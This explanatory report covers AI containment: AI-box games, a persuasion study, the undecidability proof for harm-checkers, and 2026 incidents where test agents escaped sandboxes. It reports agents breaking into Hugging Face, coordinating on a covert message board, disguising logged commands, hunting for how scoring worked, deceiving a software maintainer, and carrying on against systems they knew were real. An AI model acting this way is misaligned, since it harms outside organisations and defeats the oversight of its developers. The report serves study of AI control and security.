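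Nathan Russell played gatekeeper in March 2002 with $10 at stake, and David McFadzean did in July with $20 at stake. Both let the AI out. The wiki article *AI-box experiment* quotes Yudkowsky's account of three more games, which he played after people began to offer thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the other two and stopped playing. Other people also took up the game. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes one defeat. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, the pseudonymous player Tuxedage reports winning once as the AI and once as the gatekeeper.

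Yudkowsky calls his results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Without transcripts, outsiders can't check that the players kept to the rules or find out why a gatekeeper gave in. A gatekeeper might have decided that a reported escape would make people take the danger more seriously. The players chose to take part, and nobody knows how many games went unreported. Some players have published transcripts, but apparently mostly of games that the gatekeeper won. Even if Yudkowsky's five games were a fair sample, his three wins would be compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 95%.

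He kept the transcripts secret because he thought readers would say the same arguments would never have worked on them. He is probably right, but secrecy also prevents anyone from learning which safeguard would have helped, which designers of containers need to know.

Yudkowsky was disputing people who said they could not imagine anyone talking them into releasing the AI. A single honest release in the games is enough to show that such confidence can be misplaced, but it is little evidence of how often a real gatekeeper would fail. The rules gave the gatekeeper sole authority and ruled out consulting colleagues, which makes release easier than it should be in a well-run laboratory. They also made the AI's task harder in one respect, because a gatekeeper who accepted a dangerous design from the AI had not lost the game, although in a real test that would be a serious failure of containment.

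### Measuring persuasion

Much better evidence on AI persuasion appeared in June 2026. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 6,923 participants and nearly 19,000 conversations. The UK AI Security Institute supported the work. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI model without being told which, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

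The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, were paid to prepare and could earn bonuses for doing well. They moved opinion 8.3 points further than the control conversation did, and the AI models moved it 4.6 points further still. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI average. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI by about 21 pence.

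The most useful result for containment is that the AI had less influence over readers when the researchers limited the length and speed of its replies. The unrestricted models wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its advantage over debaters who had since received extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero.

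The slowed AI was less influential, but it still matched a very good human persuader and moved opinion by nearly ten points. Its average reply was around 50 words, which takes roughly 2,400 bits as plain text, more than 100 times as much as the whole session of 20 yes-or-no answers. Nobody has tested whether an AI could persuade someone through so few bits, but they leave no room for an argument. Strict limits on output therefore protect the gatekeeper as well as the world outside, though they make the AI less useful, as already described.

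Unlike a gatekeeper, the participants were paid survey-takers who had no duty to resist and lost nothing by changing their minds about a policy. A gatekeeper would know that the other party was an AI, would probably have written rules to follow, and could lose a job by breaking them. The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who answered again five to ten months later. Shifting average opinion is also very different from getting one determined person to take a forbidden step.

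Less reassuringly, participants were very poor at noticing false statements, and their sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was inaccurate. A gatekeeper who has to judge an AI's account of its own behaviour would need to do much better. Although the effect fades, that gives little protection if the decision is irreversible, since the gatekeeper has to be persuaded only once. Hackenburg and colleagues also did not test whether the effect builds up over repeated conversations, which an operator who works with a system every day would have.

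A developer could have several people decide whether to release the system, and Yudkowsky listed a committee of gatekeepers as a variant worth trying. However, people who read the same messages share a weakness, as the generators at Fukushima did, because an argument that convinces one is more likely to convince the others. It would be safer if at least one of them never read the system's messages and based the decision on test records the system could not alter.

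## The proof that no program can decide whether an AI will do harm

An AI system might talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it, so a developer could try giving the decision to a program that reads the system's code and works out in advance whether running it would harm anyone. In 2021 Alfonseca and colleagues published a proof that no program can do this correctly in every case. In a 2016 preprint they had called containment impossible in principle, but in the published version they narrowed this claim to "total containment".

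The proof is short because most of the work was done decades earlier, by mathematicians who wanted to know whether programs ever finish.

### Programs that never finish

A program that counts down from ten soon halts (stops), while one that keeps adding one to a number never does. It can be hard to tell whether a program will halt, even if it is only a few lines long. Imagine a short program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and halts if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have suspected since the eighteenth century that no such number exists (this is Goldbach's conjecture), but nobody has proved it, so nobody knows whether the program would halt. Running it may never settle the question, because a program that has run for a year could still halt tomorrow.

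The halting problem is to find a single method that can determine, in finite time, whether any given program will halt on any given input. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) gives a short proof that no such method exists. Suppose somebody has written a perfect halting checker. A programmer could then use it inside another program, called Contrary, which takes a program's code as its input. (Code is only text, so one program can read another, or a copy of itself.) Contrary runs the checker to find out whether that program would halt if given its own code as input. Contrary then loops forever if the answer is yes and halts at once if the answer is no.

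When Contrary is given its own code, it loops forever if the checker predicts that it will halt, and halts if the checker predicts that it will loop forever. The checker is wrong either way, so it can't be perfect. Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable, which means that no program can give the right answer in a finite time in every case. A checker may still be right about millions of other programs.

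Textbooks usually credit the proof that no program can decide whether any given program will halt to a 1936 paper by Alan Turing, but Hamkins and Nenu found that the word "halt" does not appear in it. Turing's machines were meant to run forever, and he proved that no procedure can tell whether a machine will ever print a given symbol, which is an equivalent problem. Stephen Kleene published the self-referential argument in 1952, and Martin Davis named the halting problem in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still think Turing deserves qualified credit.

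### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues start from a best case, in which a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than the best human minds, is perfectly contained and can hurt nobody while experts test it. They ask whether the experts could ever verify that it is safe to let out. They also assume, very generously, that somebody has defined harm precisely enough for a program to use the definition.

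Their containment procedure has two parts. Harm(R, D) takes a program R and its input D, which for a superintelligence could be as complex as the state of the world. It returns TRUE if running R on D would harm humans and FALSE if it would not. Control(R, D) then blocks the run on TRUE and allows it on FALSE. Babcock and colleagues treated a container as a barrier around a running system, but here containment is a decision about what to run, and it must block harmful programs while allowing all harmless ones.

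The proof shows that a correct Harm would solve the halting problem:

1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and then, if T finishes, runs a short routine that harms people.
3. Running T on I harms nobody by itself, because it is a pure calculation with no connection to the outside world. HaltHarm therefore does harm if T halts on I, and otherwise does none.
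4. Give HaltHarm to Harm. TRUE means that T halts on I, and FALSE means that it runs forever.

This would work for every T and every I, so Harm would be a perfect halting checker. No such checker exists, and therefore no correct Harm does either. If T is the program that searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture, Harm would have to settle the conjecture to decide whether HaltHarm is safe to run.

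The result so far is about programs in general. To apply it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it could simulate any program and take at least one harmful action. They conclude that containment, as they define it, is incomputable.

### Recognising a superintelligence

Alfonseca and colleagues also conclude that people might not know when a superintelligence had arrived, because no program can decide in general whether a machine is superintelligent. They argue that this follows from a theorem Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that any property of what a program computes is undecidable if some programs have the property and others lack it.

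The proof, which *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces, uses much the same trick as HaltHarm. Suppose a program could tell whether any other program sorts lists correctly. We could then test a program that runs T on I and then sorts the user's list. That program sorts lists correctly exactly when T halts on I, so the sorting test would solve the halting problem.

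Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects that Rice's theorem is about what a program computes, not how it computes it. Anybody can check whether a simple machine has five internal states, for example, by counting them. Fox thinks intelligence is partly a matter of speed. A version of ChatGPT that took a year over every reply would give the same answers, but few people would call it equally intelligent. If speed matters, Rice's theorem does not apply, and nobody has proved whether recognising intelligence is decidable. Fox leaves the question open.

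Fox makes the same argument about containment. Two programs can produce identical outputs while one of them briefly writes a secret into its memory and erases it, where anyone watching the memory could read it. This is close to Lampson's covert channels, and it shows that containment depends on more than outputs. But the HaltHarm proof doesn't need Rice's theorem. If the harmful routine is replaced with one that leaks a secret, a perfect leak checker would still solve the halting problem, as long as running T leaks nothing by itself. Fox's objection therefore weakens the claim about recognising superintelligence much more than the claim about harm.

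### Every program, or this one

The best-known criticism is *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, which the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge published in February 2021, after press reports had presented the original paper as showing that safe AI was impossible. The response points out that the core of the argument goes back to Rice and concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers care about particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is predictable. Likewise, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement.

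Alfonseca and colleagues accept that people can predict some programs, and they use the busy beaver to show how hard prediction can get. Among very simple machines that start with a blank tape and eventually halt, the busy beaver of a given size is the one that writes the most symbols, so finding it requires knowing which machines halt. When their paper was written, mathematicians had not settled the case of machines with five internal states, because about 40 of them seemed to run forever but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration settled that case and confirmed the leading candidate, which halts after 47,176,870 steps. The six-state case is still far from solved. People can settle particular cases, but they may need new mathematics for each increase in size, and an AI system is vastly larger than a six-state machine.

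CSER also disputes the assumption that a superintelligence could run any program. It argues that developers could build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines, and it sees no reason why solving the problems people care about would require one that does.

This is right in principle, but it requires more of developers than it seems to. Hamkins and Nenu note that the halting problem is undecidable even for one fixed machine, if that machine can run any program it receives. An agent with a command line is close to such a machine, because it can write or download a program and run it. Knowing exactly which agent is in the sandbox is therefore not enough to escape the theorem. A developer would also have to restrict what the agent can run, which would make the agent less useful.

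### Safety without a perfect checker

A developer who can't have a perfect checker could still use a strict one, which passes a program only if it can prove the program harmless and rejects everything else. Suppose the checker has an hour for each program, and the developer gives it 1,000 programs, of which 10 are harmful. It proves 300 harmless and rejects the other 700. If its proofs are sound, the rejected programs include all 10 harmful ones and 690 harmless ones. Rejecting all 1,000 would be just as safe, but would leave the developer with no programs to use.

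The theorem guarantees some loss of this kind, because any checker that always answers and never passes a harmful program must reject infinitely many harmless ones. If it wrongly rejected only a finite number, a programmer could list them as exceptions and get a perfect checker, which cannot exist. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) borrows the HaltHarm construction and applies this kind of reasoning to gates for AI agents. The theorem does not determine how useful the 300 approved programs are. They might include everything the developer needed, or they might all just print a line of text.

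The one-hour limit also addresses a complaint by Iyad Rahwan, one of the paper's six authors. In the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, he calls the containment algorithm "unusable" because it may never finish its analysis. A checker with a deadline always finishes, but it rejects more programs.

A developer can also limit the program instead of the checker. If HaltHarm may run for only a million steps, the checker can simulate those steps and determine whether the program reaches the harmful routine. Or a monitor could let HaltHarm run and block the harmful routine when the program calls it, without first determining whether T would halt. The monitor would need to detect harm just before it happens, which is easy when the routine is labelled and much harder when an agent issues an ordinary-looking command.

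Isolation requires no prediction. A computer with no connection to a power station can't switch it off, whatever program it runs. Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, overlooks this and reads the theorem as showing that any effective containment strategy would have to simulate the AI in every possible scenario. That is true of Harm, but an air gap works without simulating anything. Haider's practical advice, more moderate than the title suggests, is to stop looking for perfect control and work on detecting and limiting bad behaviour instead.

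Alfonseca and colleagues would probably reply that these methods work by giving up what makes a superintelligence worth having. They say that formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those that schedule trains. People would want a superintelligence to work on epidemics and climate change, with the whole world as its input. But this objection, like Lampson's to total isolation, is about how much usefulness would be lost, and the theorem doesn't establish that. Alfonseca and colleagues also concede that approximate methods might get the error rate arbitrarily low, though never to zero. According to Yuan (2021), Alfonseca said the theorem would be "just a theoretical exercise" if human-level AI never arrived.

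A checker that errs on one in a million ordinary programs could err far more often on programs written to get past it. CSER says that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort, and that engineers almost never need to worry about one. That holds for engineers who want their programs to work, but an agent trying to get its code past a checker might make the effort. Rejecting every program the checker can't prove safe avoids this problem, because it excludes obscure programs too.

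### Finite computers and real models

Real computers have limited memory, so in principle the halting problem is decidable for them. A computer with M bits of memory has 2ᴹ possible states, and if it returns to an earlier state with no new input, it will repeat itself forever. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* why this is little help. With a million bits, a tiny amount by modern standards, the number of states has more than 300,000 digits. Checking one computer this way would take a much bigger computer, and checking that computer would take an even bigger one.

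A language model looks more promising, because it does a fixed amount of calculation for each word or word fragment it produces. If its input also has a fixed maximum length, a tester could in principle try every prompt. But a prompt of 40 characters, at eight bits each, already allows

2³²⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁹⁶

possibilities, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

Melo and colleagues therefore suggest having a second program, the judge, check each output and replace any it rejects with a fixed harmless one. This requires no proof about the model itself, though the model becomes less useful if the judge steps in often. The guarantee covers single outputs, but an agent produces a long series of them. One command might copy a private file into a shared folder, and a later one might make that folder public. A judge that checks each command separately could approve both. Melo and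 colleagues would also limit how many steps an agent may take, so that the question stays decidable, but the number of possible sequences, like the number of possible prompts, soon becomes too large to check.

Judging what counts as harm is the harder problem. Alfonseca and colleagues assumed a precise definition of harm, and nobody has one. Whether an email does harm depends on who reads it and what they do next, which analysing the code cannot show. CSER's confidence in engineers also does not apply well to current AI. Engineers can reason about software because people wrote it, often in a style meant to make it easy to check, but training produces billions of weights that nobody wrote. CSER warns that complex programs may remain unpredictable in practice.

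It is probably easier to prove things about the container than about the model inside it. The program that passes an agent's messages to the network can be short and designed to be easy to verify. A proof that it forwards messages only to approved addresses would hold however clever the agent was, as long as the hardware behaved as the proof assumed. The proof wouldn't cover what the agent might do to the computers at those addresses.

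## Test agents that reached outside systems in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had an approved connection to an internal server that supplied them with software. They used flaws in that server to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

### What the agents were supposed to be doing

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can turn a known weakness in a program into a working attack. An agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of data, called a flag, from a separate practice machine. The agents were told which weakness to use in each task and that any other route would count as a failure. As is usual in such tests, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally stop customers from using its models for hacking.

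Each agent had its own sandbox, with no direct internet connection and no intended way to contact other agents. OpenAI says that when agents needed to install programs, they got them from an internal package server, so the sandboxes never had to contact public websites themselves. The boundary therefore depended on a complicated piece of commercial software that thousands of sandboxes shared.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model. OpenAI had trained the research model to persist at long tasks and to collaborate with other agents.

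Some of the tasks probably had no solution. OpenAI's tests had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with each other were among those 198. An agent that rarely gave up could make progress on an impossible task only by breaking the rules.

### Two months of warnings

The incidents began during ordinary training on 8 May, when an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked documents that it could not open without internet access. OpenAI had not intended the task to be impossible. The agent tried to make the package server fetch the documents, failed, and left a stray file behind. Four days later another agent left a note on the server asking whether anyone had a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the server as a message board.

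On 26 May, agents got onto the internet through the server, partly by using information from the board. An OpenAI team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access around that time.

A month later, on 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator privileges on the server. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day. Staff traced it to the test and saw that agents were using the server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network, but the on-call responders advised that the run didn't need to stop. It continued until the agents' traffic crashed the server on 4 July. OpenAI discovered only then that someone had taken over the server. It built a new one, removed a login that many sandboxes had shared, blocked the flaws it knew about and told the manufacturer.

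Testing resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the new server started up.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some of the signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI says this was because the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or grasp its significance at the time. The June alarm was probably also hard to interpret, because probing a network is suspicious in most programs but looks much like an agent doing its job in a hacking test.

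### 1,200 agents and a message board

OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

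The new board was a covert channel of the kind Lampson described in 1973, because it used a part of the rebuilt server that nobody had designed for messages. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when the earlier board existed, and it thinks that rewards for improvised collaboration in training probably made the idea of a board more obvious in July. Weak containment during training may therefore have taught the model how to get around containment later.

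The agents divided up the work. One handed out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board during its active periods. Others ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task so the rest could learn from the result. An agent acting as a recruiter would look for others with little budget left and press them to volunteer.

Within hours the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could produce the correct flag for any task. They did not submit the flags because they expected the scoring program to check the record of their actions and fail anyone who had not used the specified weakness. OpenAI had never built such a check. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, the agents could have submitted their flags and passed. Instead they spent days trying to find out how the scoring worked, which they hoped to learn from records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging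 Face.

OpenAI says the agents were trying to find the solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think that learning about the scoring program was a stronger motive, because many agents were already confident that their task had no solution. Keeping answers off the internet would remove the first motive but not the second.

On 10 July an agent found working login keys for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the board. The next day agents used exposed keys and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems to break in. More than 90% of the agents that had been using the board for at least four hours joined the attack, although they acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was outside their task. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code in one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator-level access in several. They also copied four private collections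 of code.

### Hugging Face noticed first

Hugging Face, which uses a language model to sort its security alerts, detected the intrusion from a combination of signals. It cut the agents off on 13 July, about two days after they broke in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system, but the company did not know who was running the system or which model it used.

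The investigators wanted AI help with a log of more than 17,000 events. Commercial models refused because their safeguards could not distinguish someone studying an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face therefore used a freely downloadable model on its own computers. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later reconstruction that covers about 17,600 actions over five days.

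On 17 July OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked the company whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later OpenAI's agents took control of part of OpenAI's own research network. This finally set off an alarm, and staff stopped the tests. On 20 July OpenAI staff found Hugging Face login keys among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the keys after the attack, and the companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident.

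OpenAI announced this on 21 July, after Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to the police. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI took 12 days after its agents regained internet access to connect them with the attack, and it needed the victim's help. It says that its current monitoring system, which reads a model's reasoning as well as its actions, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, though OpenAI now knows what to look for. Better alarms would also have made little difference on 27 June, when the alarm worked but the run continued.

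### What OpenAI and METR concluded

OpenAI's main security lesson is that developers need several independent controls. Thousands of sandboxes provided little isolation once they were all connected to the same faulty package server, a shared weakness like the flood-prone site at Fukushima.

The message board made this worse because its posts remained after a run ended, so each agent could start from what earlier ones had learned. Leftover files had the same effect. On 19 July, agents running on another OpenAI model found keys and code from the earlier break-in and used them to regain control of the package server.

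OpenAI also blames training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing it. The agent found a way to copy the original, and training rewarded it for doing so. During one of the training runs used to produce the research model, agents probed systems outside their task increasingly often.

After the incident, OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software that its customers get, and attempts to break into other systems became more than 100 times rarer. That is a large improvement, but it is not containment by itself. A hundredfold drop would still leave seven of 700 attackers, and one agent was enough to start the message board.

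METR's inquiry was independent, within limits that OpenAI set. The three researchers spent six days on the premises. OpenAI chose the period they studied and could remove non-public information from their report, though they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. Their remit did not include judging whether the safeguards or OpenAI's response had been adequate. They had about 1,300 records to read, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they gave much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They could not rule out that the model misled them.

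Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the agents had disguised some of their actions, so that the record showed one command while the computer ran another. All the cases they found were small, obvious trials. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors use, which is hard to reconcile with the altered entries in the records it gave METR. Altered records are a containment failure by Babcock and colleagues' definition, even if the agent never reached Hugging Face.

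### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude broke into a real organisation's systems. The six runs made up three incidents, the earliest in April. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day.

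The tests ran on a network belonging to Irregular, an outside testing company. The instructions told Claude that everything was simulated and that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic meant that it did have access, so it did not have to escape. This closely resembles the case of the misconfigured practice server described near the start.

Three models responded in three ways:

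- Claude Opus 4.7 had to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. In four runs it attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Each time it eventually recognised that the system was real, and it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped program in a public software library, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real computers. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used login details from it to get further into that company's systems.
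- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

By the end of July, Anthropic had managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything. They might never have found out if Anthropic had not looked.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. An operational failure explains well how Claude got onto the internet, but less well why two of the models continued. Mythos 5 had reasoned early on that publishing the program would be wrong if the internet were real. It then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have. The company is encouraged that the newest model stopped, but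 warns against concluding much from three incidents.

### A test with the internet switched on

The *Incident Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' hacking filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

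In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one of the maintainers to approve the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. AISI found no lasting harm, but says that in several cases the outcome depended on somebody being careful rather than on a technical barrier.

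The agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and reused accounts it had created. This happened on a public website and involved no faulty package server, so the collaboration at OpenAI was not due only to the set-up there.

AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the first of these actions, and ended every run within an hour. As at OpenAI, some agents had reason to think they could not finish the task honestly. A mistake in the instructions sometimes led them to believe no permitted solution existed. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

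The agents never left AISI's sandbox, which successfully protected the institute's own systems. Only the agents' own restraint protected the rest of the world. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes in its summary of the technical report that AISI had also not told the agents what they must not do online. Such an instruction might have helped, but it would still have relied on the agents following it.

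### Another way out in September

OpenAI had another incident on 20 September, after it had begun rebuilding its defences. An agent in a training run got past a filter on internet addresses and sent a query to an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and later paused other work with its most capable models. The harm seems to have been slight. Like the first incidents in May, this one happened in training, so stricter rules for hacking tests alone would miss some of the risk.

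| Case | Intended boundary | What failed | Who noticed, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Separate sandboxes with no internet access | Unknown flaws in a shared package server | Hugging Face, about 2 days after the break-in; OpenAI made the connection 12 days after its agents regained internet access |
| Anthropic, from April | A simulated network with no internet access | Somebody left the connection open | Anthropic, about 3 months after the earliest incident |
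| AISI, July | A sandbox around AISI's systems, with internet access allowed | Nothing limited what agents did online | AISI, 3 days after the first action |
| OpenAI, September | A training run behind an internet filter | The agent got past the filter | OpenAI stopped the run and reported it by 25 September |

METR had already documented 44 other cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The true number is probably higher, because most developers have reasons not to look very hard for such cases, and the Anthropic incidents went unnoticed until an embarrassing incident at another company prompted a search.

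Some people suspected that the developers were advertising how powerful their products were, as Pinsent Masons mentions. This fits the facts poorly, because Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police before anyone knew whose agents were responsible, and AISI does not sell models.

### Careless engineers or clever agents?

A more serious dispute is whether these incidents reveal something new about AI or only familiar carelessness about security. *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, from the SANS Internet Storm Center, a service that tracks attacks on computer networks, takes the second view. It argues that the attacker in the Hugging Face incident used familiar methods, though with new speed and independence. It recommends isolating whatever runs code and closely monitoring the login keys that programs use.

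Anthropic's incidents support this reading almost completely. The connection was open, and Claude got into the companies' systems with basic methods such as guessing weak passwords. Trying to load a public web page from the practice network before the tests could have revealed the mistake. AISI's case supports it too, since the institute could have limited which sites the agents could change. Even at OpenAI, many sandboxes shared a login, and staff let the June run continue after an alarm. On 19 July the agents got further into OpenAI's network through a publicly known flaw that nobody had fixed on that machine.

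Events at OpenAI after 5 July are the best evidence for the other reading. Staff had found the break-in, rebuilt the server and blocked the flaws they knew about. Within two days, the agents had found new flaws and got out again. A check of the settings could not have revealed these flaws, because neither OpenAI nor the manufacturer knew of them. The designers of sealed AI systems had feared that agents would have more information about the container than the people who run it.

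A security engineer would reply that every large program has undiscovered flaws and that a good design allows for them. The agents would have gained much less by taking over the package server if it had had no route to the internet. This reply is strong because none of the four cases shows an agent defeating a container that was both well designed and well monitored, so the cases don't show that such a container is impossible. The September incident might come closer because OpenAI had already strengthened its defences, but too little is public about the filter to tell.

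Even when a breach results from a lapse, it also depends on what the agents can do. Tens of thousands of persistent agents will find a mistake that a few weaker ones would have missed. A developer who sees only carelessness may fix the mistake and stop there, but the same container may need a new test with every new model.

AISI's account supports this. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits that it did not reconsider that judgment quickly enough as the models improved.

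## Training without live internet access, and testing whether the container holds

Before the incidents of July 2026, some of AISI's own researchers had measured how quickly models were getting better at breaking out of sandboxes.

### What tests had shown before July 2026

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 tasks in which an agent tries to escape from a software container. Containers are a common, lightweight kind of sandbox that separates programs from each other but lets them share the host computer's kernel, the core of its operating system. Six tasks have a weakness in the kernel, eight in the software that runs each container, and four in the software that manages many containers across several machines.

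All the weaknesses were of known types, either mistakes in the settings or published flaws that the researchers had deliberately reintroduced. The researchers told the agent to escape but not which weakness it would find. It succeeded if it read a hidden file on the host. The host was a virtual machine, so an agent that escaped the first sandbox was still inside a second one. Each model made five attempts at each task, using up to 2.5 million tokens (words or word fragments) per attempt.

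GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 escaped in about half of their attempts, while two smaller models escaped in less than a fifth. The large models did well on tasks that an expert could solve within half an hour. They succeeded in 40% of attempts at the middle level of difficulty and in none at the two hardest levels. Each tenfold increase in the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Many attempts cost about a dollar.

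Then Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, less than five months after it released Opus 4.5. Mythos Preview escaped at least once on every task, including the hardest, and Marchand and colleagues updated their paper to say that the benchmark could no longer measure the best models. A little of this improvement came from a larger token budget, because the newer models could use 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the original limit. But all 14 of Mythos Preview's failures happened in runs where the sandbox crashed, so we can learn little from them about the limits of its ability.

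The benchmark measures whether an unmonitored model can find and use a hole that somebody has left open, not how often a well-maintained sandbox has such a hole. Still, the models also found four ways out that the researchers had not intended, even though specialists in sandbox escapes had built the environment. Marchand and colleagues advise developers not to rely on ordinary software containers alone. They cite Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends a virtual machine as the minimum.

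Anthropic's safety report on Mythos Preview describes a test closer to real use. A simulated user told an early version of the model to break out of a secured sandbox and send a message to the researcher running the test. The sandbox was meant to reach only a few approved services, but the model gained much wider internet access and emailed the researcher. It also posted details of its method on several obscure public websites, which nobody had asked it to do. The escape is evidence of the model's ability, but because the user had requested it, only the postings show the model going beyond its instructions.

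### An offline copy of the web

Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI switched off internet access for only some sandboxed tasks. Afterwards it paused all work in its research clusters in which a frontier model could run code or use tools that could reach the internet, then examined each type of work before letting it restart. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) sets a new rule for riskier work: taking over one program or supporting service should not give an agent access to the internet or to other internal networks. The package server had not met this standard. OpenAI also removed shared services that might have similar flaws.

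The larger change was to stop using the live web for training. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes an "offline world" of saved and indexed web pages. Agents still have browsers, programming tools and applications, but nothing they do reaches a live website. OpenAI says that training and most evaluations do not need the real internet. Huxiu's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026) notes that researchers had already built smaller environments of this kind, such as WebArena. OpenAI now uses its version for all reinforcement learning on frontier models.

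Training on a saved copy of the web makes isolation much less limiting. An agent needs the current web to answer a customer's questions, but it can learn how to search using last month's copy.

The copy is never complete, though, and that caused the incident of 20 September, when a research model had to work out who had written a blog post. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026), the model's search tool returned nothing useful, so it tried to reach ordinary search engines, failed, and then found a misconfigured service that still passed requests to the outside world. A task that an agent can't finish with the material provided gives it a reason to look for a way out, as the unsolved hacking tasks had done in July. Building a good container therefore includes checking that the tasks inside it are possible.

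OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days, blocked the route at two independent layers, and resumed on 1 October. It abandoned further training of the model that had got out.

Training agents only on saved copies of websites, where their actions harm no one, might also make them more likely to mistake the live web for a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 had already carried on with a real attack after persuading itself that the internet around it was simulated. The link to offline training is speculative, but developers could test it by comparing models trained with and without live access.

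### The connections that remained

OpenAI's agents now run in restricted software containers inside virtual machines, each with its own kernel. Firewalls surround the machines, and separate controls determine which accounts can use which services.

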